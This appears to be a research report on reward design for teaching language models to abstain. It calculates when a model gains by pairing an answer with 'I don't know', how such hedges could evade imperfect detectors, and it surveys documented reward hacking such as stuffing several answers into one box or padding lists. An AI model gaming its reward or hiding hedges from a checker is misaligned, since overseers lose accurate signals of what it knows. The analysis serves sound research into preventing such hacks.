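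Adding two rewards together creates a different incentive. Suppose one function gives 1 for a correct answer and −λ for a wrong one, and another adds a whenever "I don't know" appears. If a is positive, hedging earns a more than answering alone at every value of p. A model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by adding "I don't know" under the answer-first rule, but here it earns 1 + a instead of 1. The penalty for a wrong answer still applies, so hedging beats abstaining only where answering alone has an expected reward above zero, which in the example means p above 50%. Hedging earns more under added rewards than under the answer-first rule when p is above λ/(a + λ), or about 83% here. An engineer could easily create this incentive by accident when summing two reward functions that each work as intended.

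Hedging loses outright only in the last row of the table. That result depends on the model putting the answer and the abstention in one slot, and the same verifier may reward a hedge with a different layout.

### The incentive comes from the honesty terms

Under right-or-wrong grading, a = 0 and λ = 0, so abstaining earns nothing, and answering and hedging both earn p. Adding "I don't know" to an answer gains nothing because wrong guesses aren't penalized. Wei and colleagues observed that training under this kind of reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while their ternary reward preserved some of it. The formulas match this result for plain abstentions, but they predict no pressure for or against attaching "I don't know" to an answer.

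Hedging earns (1 − p)(a + λ) more than plain answering, where a + λ is the gap between the reward for "I don't know" and the reward for a wrong answer. A designer who wants the model to prefer admitting ignorance to guessing wrong has to make that gap positive. But under an answer-first verifier, a hedge earns that much more than a plain answer each time its guess is wrong, so widening the gap to encourage honesty also increases the advantage of hedging.

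Published reward values differ considerably. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, which Mohamadi and colleagues compare with their own design, fixes the penalty at 1 and varies a from −0.95 to 0.3, so the gap between the rewards for abstaining and for answering wrongly grows from 0.05 to 1.3. At the low end, a hedge would gain almost nothing over a plain answer, but an honest abstention would also gain almost nothing over an error. In two other designs, hedging would not earn more than both alternatives. A hedge could at best tie with a plain abstention on the short questions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, and it would do worse than a plain answer on the answerable questions in *Abstain-R1*.

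Hedging still earns more than answering or abstaining when the abstention reward depends on difficulty, but the size of the gain changes. *TIAR* derives a = 1 − 2p as the ideal abstention reward, with p estimated from the attempts at the same question. In an answer-first verifier with λ = 1, hedging would then earn 2(1 − p)² more than answering and 2p² more than abstaining. At p = 0.5 both gains are 0.5, the same as with a fixed a = 0. At p = 0.9 the gain over answering is 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the fixed reward. The difficulty-dependent reward would therefore remove most of the incentive to hedge on easy and hopeless questions, but leave it mostly unchanged when p is near 0.5.

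### One hedge in a GRPO group

Average payoffs don't train a model directly. Under GRPO, a hedge has to score above the average of its own group.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to one question, with a = 0.2 and λ = 1 as before. Three are right, two are wrong, two are plain abstentions, and one is a hedge whose guess has a 60% chance of being right. The other seven responses earn 3 − 2 + 0.4 = 1.4 in total.

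| | Hedge's guess is right (60%) | Hedge's guess is wrong (40%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Advantage of the hedge | +0.70 | 0.00 | +0.42 |
| Advantage of each right answer | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.74 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −1.30 | −1.20 | −1.26 |
| Advantage of each abstention | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

These advantages are rewards minus the group average, without division by the standard deviation. The hedge's expected advantage is 0.42. A right answer has a higher advantage, but the model can't guarantee one by answering plainly. The five plain answers average −0.06, the same as an abstention. When the hedge's guess is wrong, its reward happens to equal the group average, so its advantage is zero and training never discourages hedging in this group.

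A shorter calculation gives the same figure. The hedge earns 0.68 on average and the other seven responses earn 0.2, a difference of 0.48, and seven eighths of that is 0.42. The factor of seven eighths appears because the group average includes the hedge itself. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show more generally in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, without the division, the expected advantage in a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage.

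Dividing by the standard deviation raises the hedge's expected advantage to about 0.51 here, so the division changes little in a mixed group. It can matter a lot when nearly all the responses are alike. Che and colleagues point out that if one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the division gives that response an advantage of ±√(G − 1), or ±2.65 for a group of eight, regardless of the size of the reward or penalty.

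Suppose a model has become so cautious that the other seven responses all say "I don't know". A lone plain guess gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so training discourages guessing whenever p is below one half. A lone hedge also gets +2.65 if it is right. If it is wrong, it gets the same reward, a, as the others, so every advantage in the group is zero and the group provides no training signal. With a 10% chance of being right, the plain guess has an expected advantage of −2.12 and the hedge +0.26. Hedging would therefore give a model stuck in blanket abstention a way to start answering again without risking a negative advantage.

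Models do reach that state. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a penalty for errors. On 500 held-out questions of a kind it could answer well, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. They had restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, and a refusal ended the response, so the model could not hedge.

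At the other extreme, where the other seven responses are all correct and the lone hedge is wrong, the hedge gets −2.65, the same as a plain wrong answer would. Hedging offers no protection there because the division removes the difference between a and −λ. Without the division, the wrong hedge would get −0.70 and the wrong answer −1.75. In such lopsided groups, then, standard GRPO would favour hedging over plain answering only on hard questions, while the version without the division would favour it on easy ones too.

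Both versions are used in honesty training. Mohamadi and colleagues left out the division, while *TIAR* included it. Bereket and Leskovec argue against dividing for a separate reason. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene-perturbation experiments, the model became badly overconfident with the division and well calibrated without it.

### A model has to hedge before training can reward it

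The reward for hedging matters only if the model sometimes writes a hedge, because GRPO raises the probability of responses it has sampled. A prompt that asks for one final answer in one place may make hedges very rare.

If a model hedges with probability τ on each attempt, a group of N attempts contains no hedge with probability (1 − τ)^N, which *F-GRPO* calls the coverage factor. A group of eight therefore contains at least one hedge 7.7% of the time at τ = 1%, and 0.8% of the time at τ = 0.1%. For a group of 64, the figures are 47% and 6%. Both values of τ are illustrative, because there seem to be no published counts of how often untrained models hedge under an honesty prompt.

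Even if only a small share of groups contain a hedge, they can add up over a run. *TIAR* trained for only 20 steps, but with 64 questions per step, that gives 1,280 groups of eight attempts each. If a model hedged in 1% of attempts, about 99 of those groups would contain at least one hedge. At 0.1%, about 10 would.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a rare behavior must succeed before it becomes a habit. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which one tool usually works and another works only when the rules have changed. They then used GRPO to see whether the models would learn to switch tools. When switching was rare at the start, most runs learned it for every puzzle rule or for none. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched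 and won predicted the outcome. The chance of learning to switch was one in ten with about 10 such groups, even with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80.

If hedged guesses are right 60% of the time, a run of *TIAR*'s size would contain about 60 groups with a successful hedge at the 1% rate, and about 6 at the 0.1% rate. Based on the puzzle results, the first run would more likely than not learn to hedge, and the second probably wouldn't. These estimates are very rough, though. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues call their threshold specific to their puzzles and training recipe, and applying it here could overstate or understate the chance of learning to hedge. Only the rare action could win in a puzzle with changed rules, whereas a successful hedge often shares its group with plain right answers, which reduces its advantage. But wrong hedges can also be reinforced. In a group with seven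 plain wrong answers, a wrong hedge earns 0.2 while each of the others earns −1, which gives the hedge an advantage of +1.05 without the division.

Experiments on actual reward hacking also show that a hack can take over even if it is rare before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose graders had known loopholes, and measured how long it took for at least half of the responses to be hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and a model that rarely hacked at first could find the loophole and quickly come to exploit it more often. More attempts per prompt could also make a model reach that point sooner. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups of attempts made learning less likely, but they held the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups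 meant fewer groups.

How early a model starts hedging may depend on how often hedges accompany success. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on which bias in the reward the model exploited. It began earlier when the exploited feature tended to accompany real success at the task. "I don't know" presumably accompanies failure more often than success, at least before training, which would make hedging one of the slower hacks to appear.

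### How good a detector would have to be

A designer might try to remove the incentive by adding a check for hedges. Suppose the check catches a share d of them and gives each one a reward of c, while the rest still collect the answer-first payoff. Hedging then earns

(1 − d)(p + (1 − p)a) + dc.

In the running example, with p = 0.6, this is 0.68 − 1.68d if a caught hedge scores −1, and 0.68 − 0.68d if it scores 0. Hedging earns less than the 0.2 from answering or abstaining only if the detector catches over 29% of hedges in the first case and over 71% in the second.

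| Chance of being right | Share to catch if a caught hedge scores −1 | Share to catch if it scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 29% |
| 30% | 17% | 55% |
| 60% | 29% | 71% |
| 90% | 6% | 13% |

The 60% row requires the best detector because the gain from hedging peaks there, so a detector that is good enough for questions at the threshold is good enough for all the others.

The score for a caught hedge matters at least as much as the detector's accuracy. If a caught hedge scores −0.5, which is what Mohamadi and colleagues deduct for a format violation when λ = 1, the detector has to catch 41% of hedges to deter them. If a caught hedge counts as an abstention and earns 0.2, no imperfect detector can deter hedging, because a caught hedge earns the same as abstaining and a missed one earns more. This problem is easy to overlook in the many designs that set a = 0, where a caught hedge given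 zero earns the same as "I don't know".

If a caught hedge receives the full penalty of −λ, the share of hedges that must be caught to deter hedging at the threshold is (1 − a)/(2 + λ − a). With a = 0, this share is 33% for λ = 1 and 9% for λ = 9. A heavier penalty makes hedging more attractive when nobody checks for it, but it also reduces the share that must be caught to deter it.

These figures compare hedging with the best honest policy, but a model in training may be far from that policy. Suppose it answers every question plainly and is right 30% of the time, for an average score of −0.4. If caught hedges score −1, hedging would still beat that average until the detector caught 58% of them, whereas catching 17% would be enough to remove the advantage over a model that already abstained. If caught hedges score 0, hedging beats the −0.4 average even when the detector catches every hedge.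 Training could therefore reinforce hedging for a while because it scores better than guessing, even with a detector that would make it score worse than the best honest policy in the long run.

The calculation also treats d as fixed, as though the detector missed hedges at random, but real detectors miss particular forms. Suppose 90% of a model's hedges put "I don't know" in the answer slot, where the detector always finds it, and 10% put it in the prose, where the detector always misses it. At the start d is 0.9, higher than any figure in the table. Training would then discourage the first form and reinforce the second, so d would fall towards zero.

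## Has training been seen to teach models to cover several answers?

Several training runs have taught language models to offer more than one answer where the task called for one. In most of them, the model was rewarded if the right answer was present and was not penalized for wrong answers beside it. This is the closest documented behavior to a hedged dual output. In both, the model adds something that can be rewarded if its first guess is wrong, but a multi-answer output adds another guess, while a hedged dual output adds "I don't know".

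### A medical model that put several answers in one box

The clearest case is in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, by Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), who wanted medical language models to produce ranked lists of possible answers. For comparison, they also trained a model to give single short answers, and that model learned to exploit its reward.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used another model to turn multiple-choice exam questions into open ones. They trained with GRPO for two passes through the data, sampling eight responses per question. The prompt told the model to state its final answer in `\boxed{}`. The reward for correctness was

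R = 1 if N(y\*) is a substring of N(ŷ), and 0 otherwise,

where y\* is the reference answer, ŷ is the model's answer and N normalises the text. A second reward of equal weight checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. If the reference is "pneumonia", the answers "pneumonia" and "pneumonia, asthma or bronchitis" both earn the full reward. A different second guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore adds 0.2 to the expected correctness reward, and it can never lower it.

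After training, the model often put several answers in one box, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues call reward hacking. They don't report how often this happened, but the test scores, which did not use substring matching, give a rough idea. Exact-match accuracy after normalisation fell from 7.90% before training to 1.04% after it. Accuracy as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, which was instructed to reject any answer that offered several options joined by "or", "and" or commas, fell from 43.19% to 25.22%.

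The model seems to have retained its medical knowledge. It scored 36.80% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 31.24% for the original model when prompted to reason step by step. A related model, trained on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored 46.33% on the open-ended versions when graded by the judge. So the drop probably came mostly from how the model presented its answers.

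Taveekitworachai and colleagues also link this habit to the drop in the model's judge-assessed score on ranked lists, from 39.96% to 3.59%. They saw single list items that contained several answers. But a formatting failure probably contributed more to the drop. Valid lists averaged 3.01 items, but the average was 0.29 when empty lists were counted as zero, so only about one response in ten contained a valid list. When the researchers removed the step-by-step instructions from the training prompt, the list score rose to 49.93%, while exact-match accuracy on single answers stayed at 0.95%.

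The same substring reward affected other starting models quite differently. The table gives percentage accuracy on the open questions before and after training.

| Starting model | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.90 | 1.04 | 43.19 | 25.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5.68 | 0.84 | 35.66 | 27.60 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10.47 | 8.56 | 47.22 | 44.97 |
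| OpenThinker3-7B | 5.27 | 4.67 | 31.03 | 39.78 |
| m1-7B | 7.65 | 6.88 | 38.97 | 45.54 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 0.82 | 3.94 | 9.46 | 38.35 |

Exact-match accuracy collapsed only for the two Qwen2.5 Instruct models. The last three models in the table descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but had further training in reasoning, and they improved according to the judge. Failing exact match is an imperfect sign of multi-answer outputs, because a long-winded single answer fails too. Still, the figures suggest that a reward with this gap doesn't always produce the hack, and that the model's behavior before training matters.

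The training reward would have been a poor warning sign. Across all the reinforcement learning runs in the study, higher final reward did not reliably go with better test performance (correlation −0.27).

### Lists with hundreds of items

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried three rewards for ranked lists. The first gave full reward if any item contained the reference answer. The second divided that reward by the position of the first correct item, so a correct answer in third place earned one third. The third also depended on position, but a language-model judge decided which items matched. Under the first two, adding extra items to the end of a list did not lower the reward.

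With the first reward, four of the six starting models ended up writing lists averaging 773 to 831 items. With the second, three of those four still averaged over 700. The researchers suggest that the models may have repeated themselves towards the end of a list and become less likely to produce the token that ends a response, although the result looks like the same hack on a larger scale.

Several of their figures support this. In the four models with the longest lists under the first reward, the correct answer came between fourth and ninth place on average, so the hundreds of items after it can have added little reward. Those responses averaged about 8,000 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit that the researchers set for most models in their prompting tests, so the lists may have ended only because they reached a token limit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also averaged 186 items per list before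 this training, when prompted to reason step by step. The rewards may not have caused the long lists, but they gave no incentive to end them sooner.

An appendix to the study tests a reason to stop. It multiplies the reward by

max(0, 1 − k(L − 1)),

where L is the number of items and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 0.3, a correct answer earns 1 in a list of one, 0.7 in a list of two, 0.4 in a list of three, 0.1 in a list of four and nothing in a longer list. By calculation, a second item is then worth adding only if its chance of being right is more than three sevenths of the first item's. The table shows the effect on models trained with the first list reward. Accuracy is the percentage of lists in which the judge found the correct answer.

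| Starting model | Items, no penalty | Items, k = 0.3 | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 808 | 1.35 | 59.82 | 26.65 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 831 | 1.41 | 56.98 | 26.86 |
| m1-7B | 773 | 1.22 | 66.34 | 33.23 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 4.83 | 1.31 | 57.29 | 33.55 |

The penalty almost eliminated lists and roughly halved accuracy. Much of that loss is unavoidable, since a one-item list has only one chance to be right. The same penalty can help when a task requires a single answer. In another test, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the second list reward, setting k = 0.1 shortened the average list from 4.71 items to 1.52 and raised judge-scored accuracy on single-answer questions from 34.55% to 47.23%.

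Counting the items in a list does not catch several answers inside one item. The researchers saw this when they simplified the instructions to the judge that assigned the third reward, removing all 14 rules against gaming, including one that rejected any item with several answers. The model trained with the simplified instructions gave vague or grouped answers, which raised its training reward. Judged under the full instructions, its list accuracy was 31.84%, compared with 60.90% for the model trained with them. Its lists were also shorter, at 3.53 items instead of 4.46, so a limit on list length would not have exposed the problem.

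### Other rewards for including the right answer

Models trained to search for documents before answering have shown milder versions of this behaviour. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B to do this. One of them, cover exact match, rewards any answer that contains the reference, much like the medical reward. The model trained on it often gave long responses that included the right answer among extraneous information, though that information may not have been rival answers. The harm was modest. On the HotpotQA test, this model's exact-match accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on F1, a score that also takes account of surplus words.

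A strict exact-match reward removes the incentive to add anything to an answer. The model trained on it gave shorter responses but averaged only 39.7% across three tests, compared with about 60% for the other two models, even though the tests accepted any answer that contained the reference answer.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *ZeroSearch* that an exact match reward led the model, in early experiments, to write excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the correct one. A strict exact match could not have rewarded this, because one extra word makes the match fail. The reward may have been looser than its name suggests, or the long answers may have had another cause, so this case is weaker evidence than it first appears.

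Both groups settled on F1, which is twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference, divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is one word, giving that word alone scores 1, and adding one wrong word lowers the score to 2/3. This reduces the incentive to list answers but doesn't remove it. If two one-word answers each have a 50% chance of being right, naming one scores 1/2 on average, while naming both scores 2/3. More generally, naming both scores higher on average than naming only the likelier one when the second answer is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

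*GRASP* (2026), which also trains a model to search, guards against this by scoring only the last answer span and capping the answer reward at 0.25 if a response contains more than ten opening or closing answer tags. The cap is meant to stop the model from collecting F1 by brute force, and the paper describes it as a safeguard, not as a response to an observed hack.

In *MaskSearch* (2025), the initial reward was token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The model raised it by adding a lot of irrelevant text. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing candidate answers within the space available. Using a language-model grader instead raised performance by 34.71 and 19.48 over the two earlier rewards. A language model also graded the test, so some of that gain could reflect similar standards in training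 and testing.

Models also learn to give extra items on tasks that call for several, if the reward counts the right ones and ignores the rest. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model trained to use chemistry software learned to call every tool when the reward measured only recall. Adding a term for precision, the share of calls that were right, raised its F1 for choosing tools from 32.82 to 95.38. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that named many emotions, which improved its chance of matching the label. Its designers added length penalties to counter this.

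Models can also exploit rewards that include precision. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques resembling those of human reviewers. Rewarding recall led the model to write too many critiques, and its benchmark performance got worse as its training reward rose. With an F1-based reward, which also counts precision, it eventually learned to repeat identical critiques, so the researchers had to tell the grader to check for repetition.

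A model can also cover many answers without listing them. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that, after more than 500 training iterations in a pilot experiment, a model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some language-model graders accepted this, and a rule that counts answers would count it as only one.

Training doesn't always make repeated answer slots more common, though. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), models solving mathematics problems produced repeated `\boxed` markers at the start of training. The repetition disappeared within 15 steps, whether the reward was for correct answers or only for format and length. The repeated markers seem to have been formatting errors, not alternative guesses, but their disappearance shows that training can quickly remove a messy form of output when the reward doesn't favour it.

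### One answer slot per response

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem by making the required output format stricter. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another.

Xie and colleagues consistently saw reward hacking with their early, imperfect rules. The model repeatedly guessed answers without proper reasoning, and it sometimes went back to thinking after it had already answered. It also skipped the reasoning, put reasoning in the answer slot, added irrelevant nonsense to its answer, and wrote filler such as "thinking process here". They give no counts and don't say whether the repeated guesses were different answers or which of them the parser accepted, so this is weaker evidence of answer enumeration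 than the medical study.

They refined the rules until they considered the reward "nearly unhackable". Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order. A correct format scored 1 and an incorrect one −1. The answer scored a further 2 if it fully matched the reference, −1.5 if it didn't, and −2 if it was missing or unreadable.

The once-only rule blocks any response with two answer slots, including dual outputs that put the answer in one slot and the abstention in another. It doesn't limit what goes into a single slot, and the medical model put all its answers in one box. The other half of Xie and colleagues' reward covers this case by requiring the contents of the slot to match the whole solution.

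### Rewards that encourage saying less

If a reward counts errors but not omissions, a model can exploit it by saying less, rather than by covering several answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compared two ways of rewarding factual accuracy in longer answers. VeriScore splits a response into claims and rewards the percentage supported by retrieved documents. The paper's method, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, gives 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise.

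The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests in which a language model judges the overall quality of responses.

| | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Both rewards reduced errors, but VeriScore also clearly lowered quality. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, models could raise their VeriScore with true but irrelevant facts, or with statements too general to be wrong. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version describes the hack as producing "fewer or more generic claims".

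The binary reward also led to fewer claims, mainly by removing wrong ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. This reward could also be gamed. When the penalty for drifting away from the original model was too weak, the trained model wrote very short, uninformative responses with little to get wrong. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

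On short questions, this reward never makes abstaining worse than answering, but the trained model didn't always abstain. It abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes this to the drift penalty, which favours keeping answers the original model would have got right. Training may therefore not end with the behaviour the reward favours most, so the reward alone may not predict whether a model will hedge.

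### From extra answers to an added "I don't know"

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when the reward is 1 or 0, the training objective depends only on how likely the verifier is to accept a response. Accepted errors therefore earn the same reward as correct answers. Similarly, an answer-first verifier gives a hedged response that contains the right answer the same reward as the right answer alone. The medical model shows that ordinary GRPO training can reinforce a response that exploits the verifier without anyone demonstrating it to the model.

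Extra guesses, however, earn more reward because they can turn a wrong response into a right one. Adding "I don't know" never does this, so a hedge can earn more than a plain answer only if the reward gives separate credit for abstaining. The substring, recall and F1 rewards above gave no such credit, so the lack of reported hedges in those runs is no evidence that models would avoid them under an honesty reward.

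Where models have an incentive to add "I don't know" to an answer, it can be larger than the incentive to list several answers. Under substring matching, a second guess with a 20% chance of being right adds 0.2 to the expected reward. Adding "I don't know" gained 0.48 in the earlier example, where the answer had a 60% chance of being right.

However, models probably list alternatives more readily than they contradict themselves. Doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues say that giving several answers seemed natural for their model. An answer followed by "I don't know" is stranger, so training may find fewer examples to reinforce. But a prompt for honesty training includes the abstention phrase, which should make accidental combinations of an answer and an abstention more common than they would be in the medical runs.

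The safeguards against listing also vary in how well they work against an answer paired with an abstention. A rule against several answers in one slot may not catch "pneumonia, I don't know", which contains only one. F1 would penalize it if both parts were in the slot, since the three extra words would reduce the reward for a correct one-word answer from 1 to 0.4. If the model wrote "I don't know" outside the slot, F1 would not change, and a separate search for the phrase could still give the abstention reward when the answer was wrong.

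## Have runs that reward abstention produced answers combined with "I don't know"?

At least seven projects have trained language models with a reward that treats "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer, and none seems to have reported a model that learned to answer and abstain in the same response. The closest example in their papers is one response from a model that researchers had prompted but not trained. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against the hack than it may seem, because most of the verifiers seem to give no extra reward for combining the two.

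### What the runs rewarded

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to answer or abstain on medical and mathematics questions. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used questions about periods of time, such as who was married to an actress from 1966 to 1967. Some of these questions have no answer. The table compares these runs with those of the other five projects.

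| Run | Model | Questions | Correct / abstain / wrong | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | 1 / 0 / −λ | Answer tags |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | Competition mathematics | 1 / 0 / −λ | Box |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | Medical multiple choice | 1 / 0 / −λ | One letter in a box |
| *Honesty Is a Race* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Grade-school mathematics | 1 / 0 / −λ | Final "ANSWER:" line |
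| Jha and colleagues | Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | Medical multiple choice | 1 / a / −1 | Answer tags |
| | Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | Competition mathematics | 1 / a / −1 | Box |
| *Abstain-R1* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mathematics, about 30% unanswerable | 1 / −1 / 0 if answerable; 0.3 or 1 for abstaining if not | Box inside answer tags |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Time-dependent facts | up to 2 / 1 if no answer exists, otherwise 0 / 0 plus any word overlap | Answer tags |
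| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Factual questions | 1 / 0 / −1 | Text |
| *TIAR* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | 656 factual questions | 1 / 0 / −1, with a later adjustment | Text, read by a language model |

Mohamadi and colleagues give the most detail. On logic puzzles, the model they trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. At λ = 20, the model abstained on everything. The change was more gradual in mathematics. As λ rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%.

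Their penalty for malformed output is larger than the deduction of half of λ suggests, because the deduction is added to the penalty for a wrong answer. A response that the parser can't read therefore loses 1.5λ in total, so a hedge that counts as malformed scores worse than a plain wrong answer. In the running example, with a = 0.2 and λ = 1, a detector that imposed this full penalty would have to catch only 22% of hedges to deter them, compared with 41% if it imposed the deduction alone.

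Besides its two extreme penalties, *Honesty Is a Race* tested penalties of about 1.9 and 2.9, on either side of the break-even point of 2.34. With the lower penalty, the abstention rate was 3%, compared with 2% before training. The higher penalty should have favoured abstaining, but the model still answered 94% of held-out problems, because its accuracy on the training problems rose past the new break-even threshold of about 75% within 40 steps. Since an unreadable answer received the same penalty as a wrong one, the model had no incentive in any of these runs to combine an answer with "I don't know" in its final line, at least if the parser rejected such lines. The description of the reward doesn't specify how the parser reads a line with both a number and "I don't know", and the code is not public yet.

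The medical results of Jha and colleagues, in per cent, show how differently two models can respond to the same abstention reward a.

| a | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
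| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

For these questions, a separate format reward used a regular expression to check that the reasoning and answer tags were in place. For mathematics, Jha and colleagues asked for a boxed answer but dropped the strict check so that the model could answer in its own way. This makes hedged answers more likely to get through in the mathematics runs. The reward formula covers a correct answer, "I don't know" and an incorrect answer, but not a response that is two of these at once.

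### Rewards that depend on whether an answer exists

In two of the projects, the verifier knows in advance whether a question has an answer, and this changes what a hedge could gain.

*Abstain-R1* trains a model to abstain in an unusual way on unanswerable questions, by putting "I don't know" in a box and then explaining what information is missing. The model receives 0.3 for the boxed phrase, another 0.7 if a 3-billion-parameter language model judges that the explanation matches a reference, and a format reward of 1. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, so it had seen many clean abstentions before reinforcement learning began.

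The text after the box leaves plenty of room for a guess. But on an unanswerable question there is no right answer to guess, and on an answerable one a boxed "I don't know" costs 1 point. A hedge could only help a model that can't tell which kind of question it faces. Suppose such a model puts an answer in one box and "I don't know" in another, and the verifier looks for a correct answer first. The training mixture is 70% answerable, and q is the chance of being right on those questions. The average rewards, leaving out the format reward, are:

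- **Answering:** 0.7q
- **Hedging:** 0.7(2q − 1) + 0.09, or 0.7(2q − 1) + 0.30 if the explanation is always right

Hedging then earns more than answering when q is above 87%, or above 57% with a perfect explanation. This incentive differs from the one in the fixed ternary rewards because the model would be hedging over whether the question has an answer, not whether its own answer is right. The incentive disappears if a response with a second box loses the format reward.

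Zhou and colleagues use a reward that leaves less room for combining an answer with "I don't know". When a question has an answer, the reward is an exact-match score of 0 or 1 plus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share in the same order. When a question has no answer, the model earns 1 for "No Answer" and 0 for anything else. Correct formatting adds 0.5.

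If the reference is "Pierre Fabre" and the response is "Pierre Fabre, No Answer", the exact match fails. If ROUGE-L is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, the hedge earns about 0.67 instead of the 2 that "Pierre Fabre" alone would earn. On an unanswerable question, the same response earns 0 because it isn't simply "No Answer". A looser check that accepted the phrase anywhere in the slot would treat the hedge as an abstention, giving it 1 on unanswerable questions and 0 on answerable ones. Under either check, a hedge inside the slot earns no more than a plain abstention on an unanswerable question and less than a plain right answer on an answerable one.

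The word overlap thus discourages hedging, but it also means that a wrong answer can earn partial credit and is never penalised. The trained model beat GPT-4o on exact match by 3.46 points on the easier half of the test and 5.80 on the harder half. It also recognised unanswerable questions 20% more often than a model with supervised training alone, but Zhou and colleagues still found a risk of overconfidence after reinforcement learning.

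### Rewards for factual questions

Wei and colleagues report large improvements from their ternary reward. On the CRAG test of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. A version trained with a two-valued reward got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so it hardly abstained.

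Their formula gives 1 if a response "is correct", 0 if it "is uncertain" and −1 if it "is incorrect". The response "The answer is 42. I don't know." could meet either of the first two conditions. A program that tested the conditions in that order would be an answer-first verifier, but the formula only defines the reward and doesn't show that the program did so.

*TIAR* reuses their training questions and most of their settings. Its judge, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, checks for abstention first. GRPO computes the advantages from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the method then adjusts for difficulty by adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the responses that attempted one. An earlier version put the same term into the reward instead, which shifted the group average, weakened the signal for correct answers on hard questions, and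 lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with the fixed ternary reward.

The adjustment gives no reason to hedge either, since a hedge that the judge recognises as an abstention gets the same amount as a plain "I don't know".

### A dual output from a prompted model

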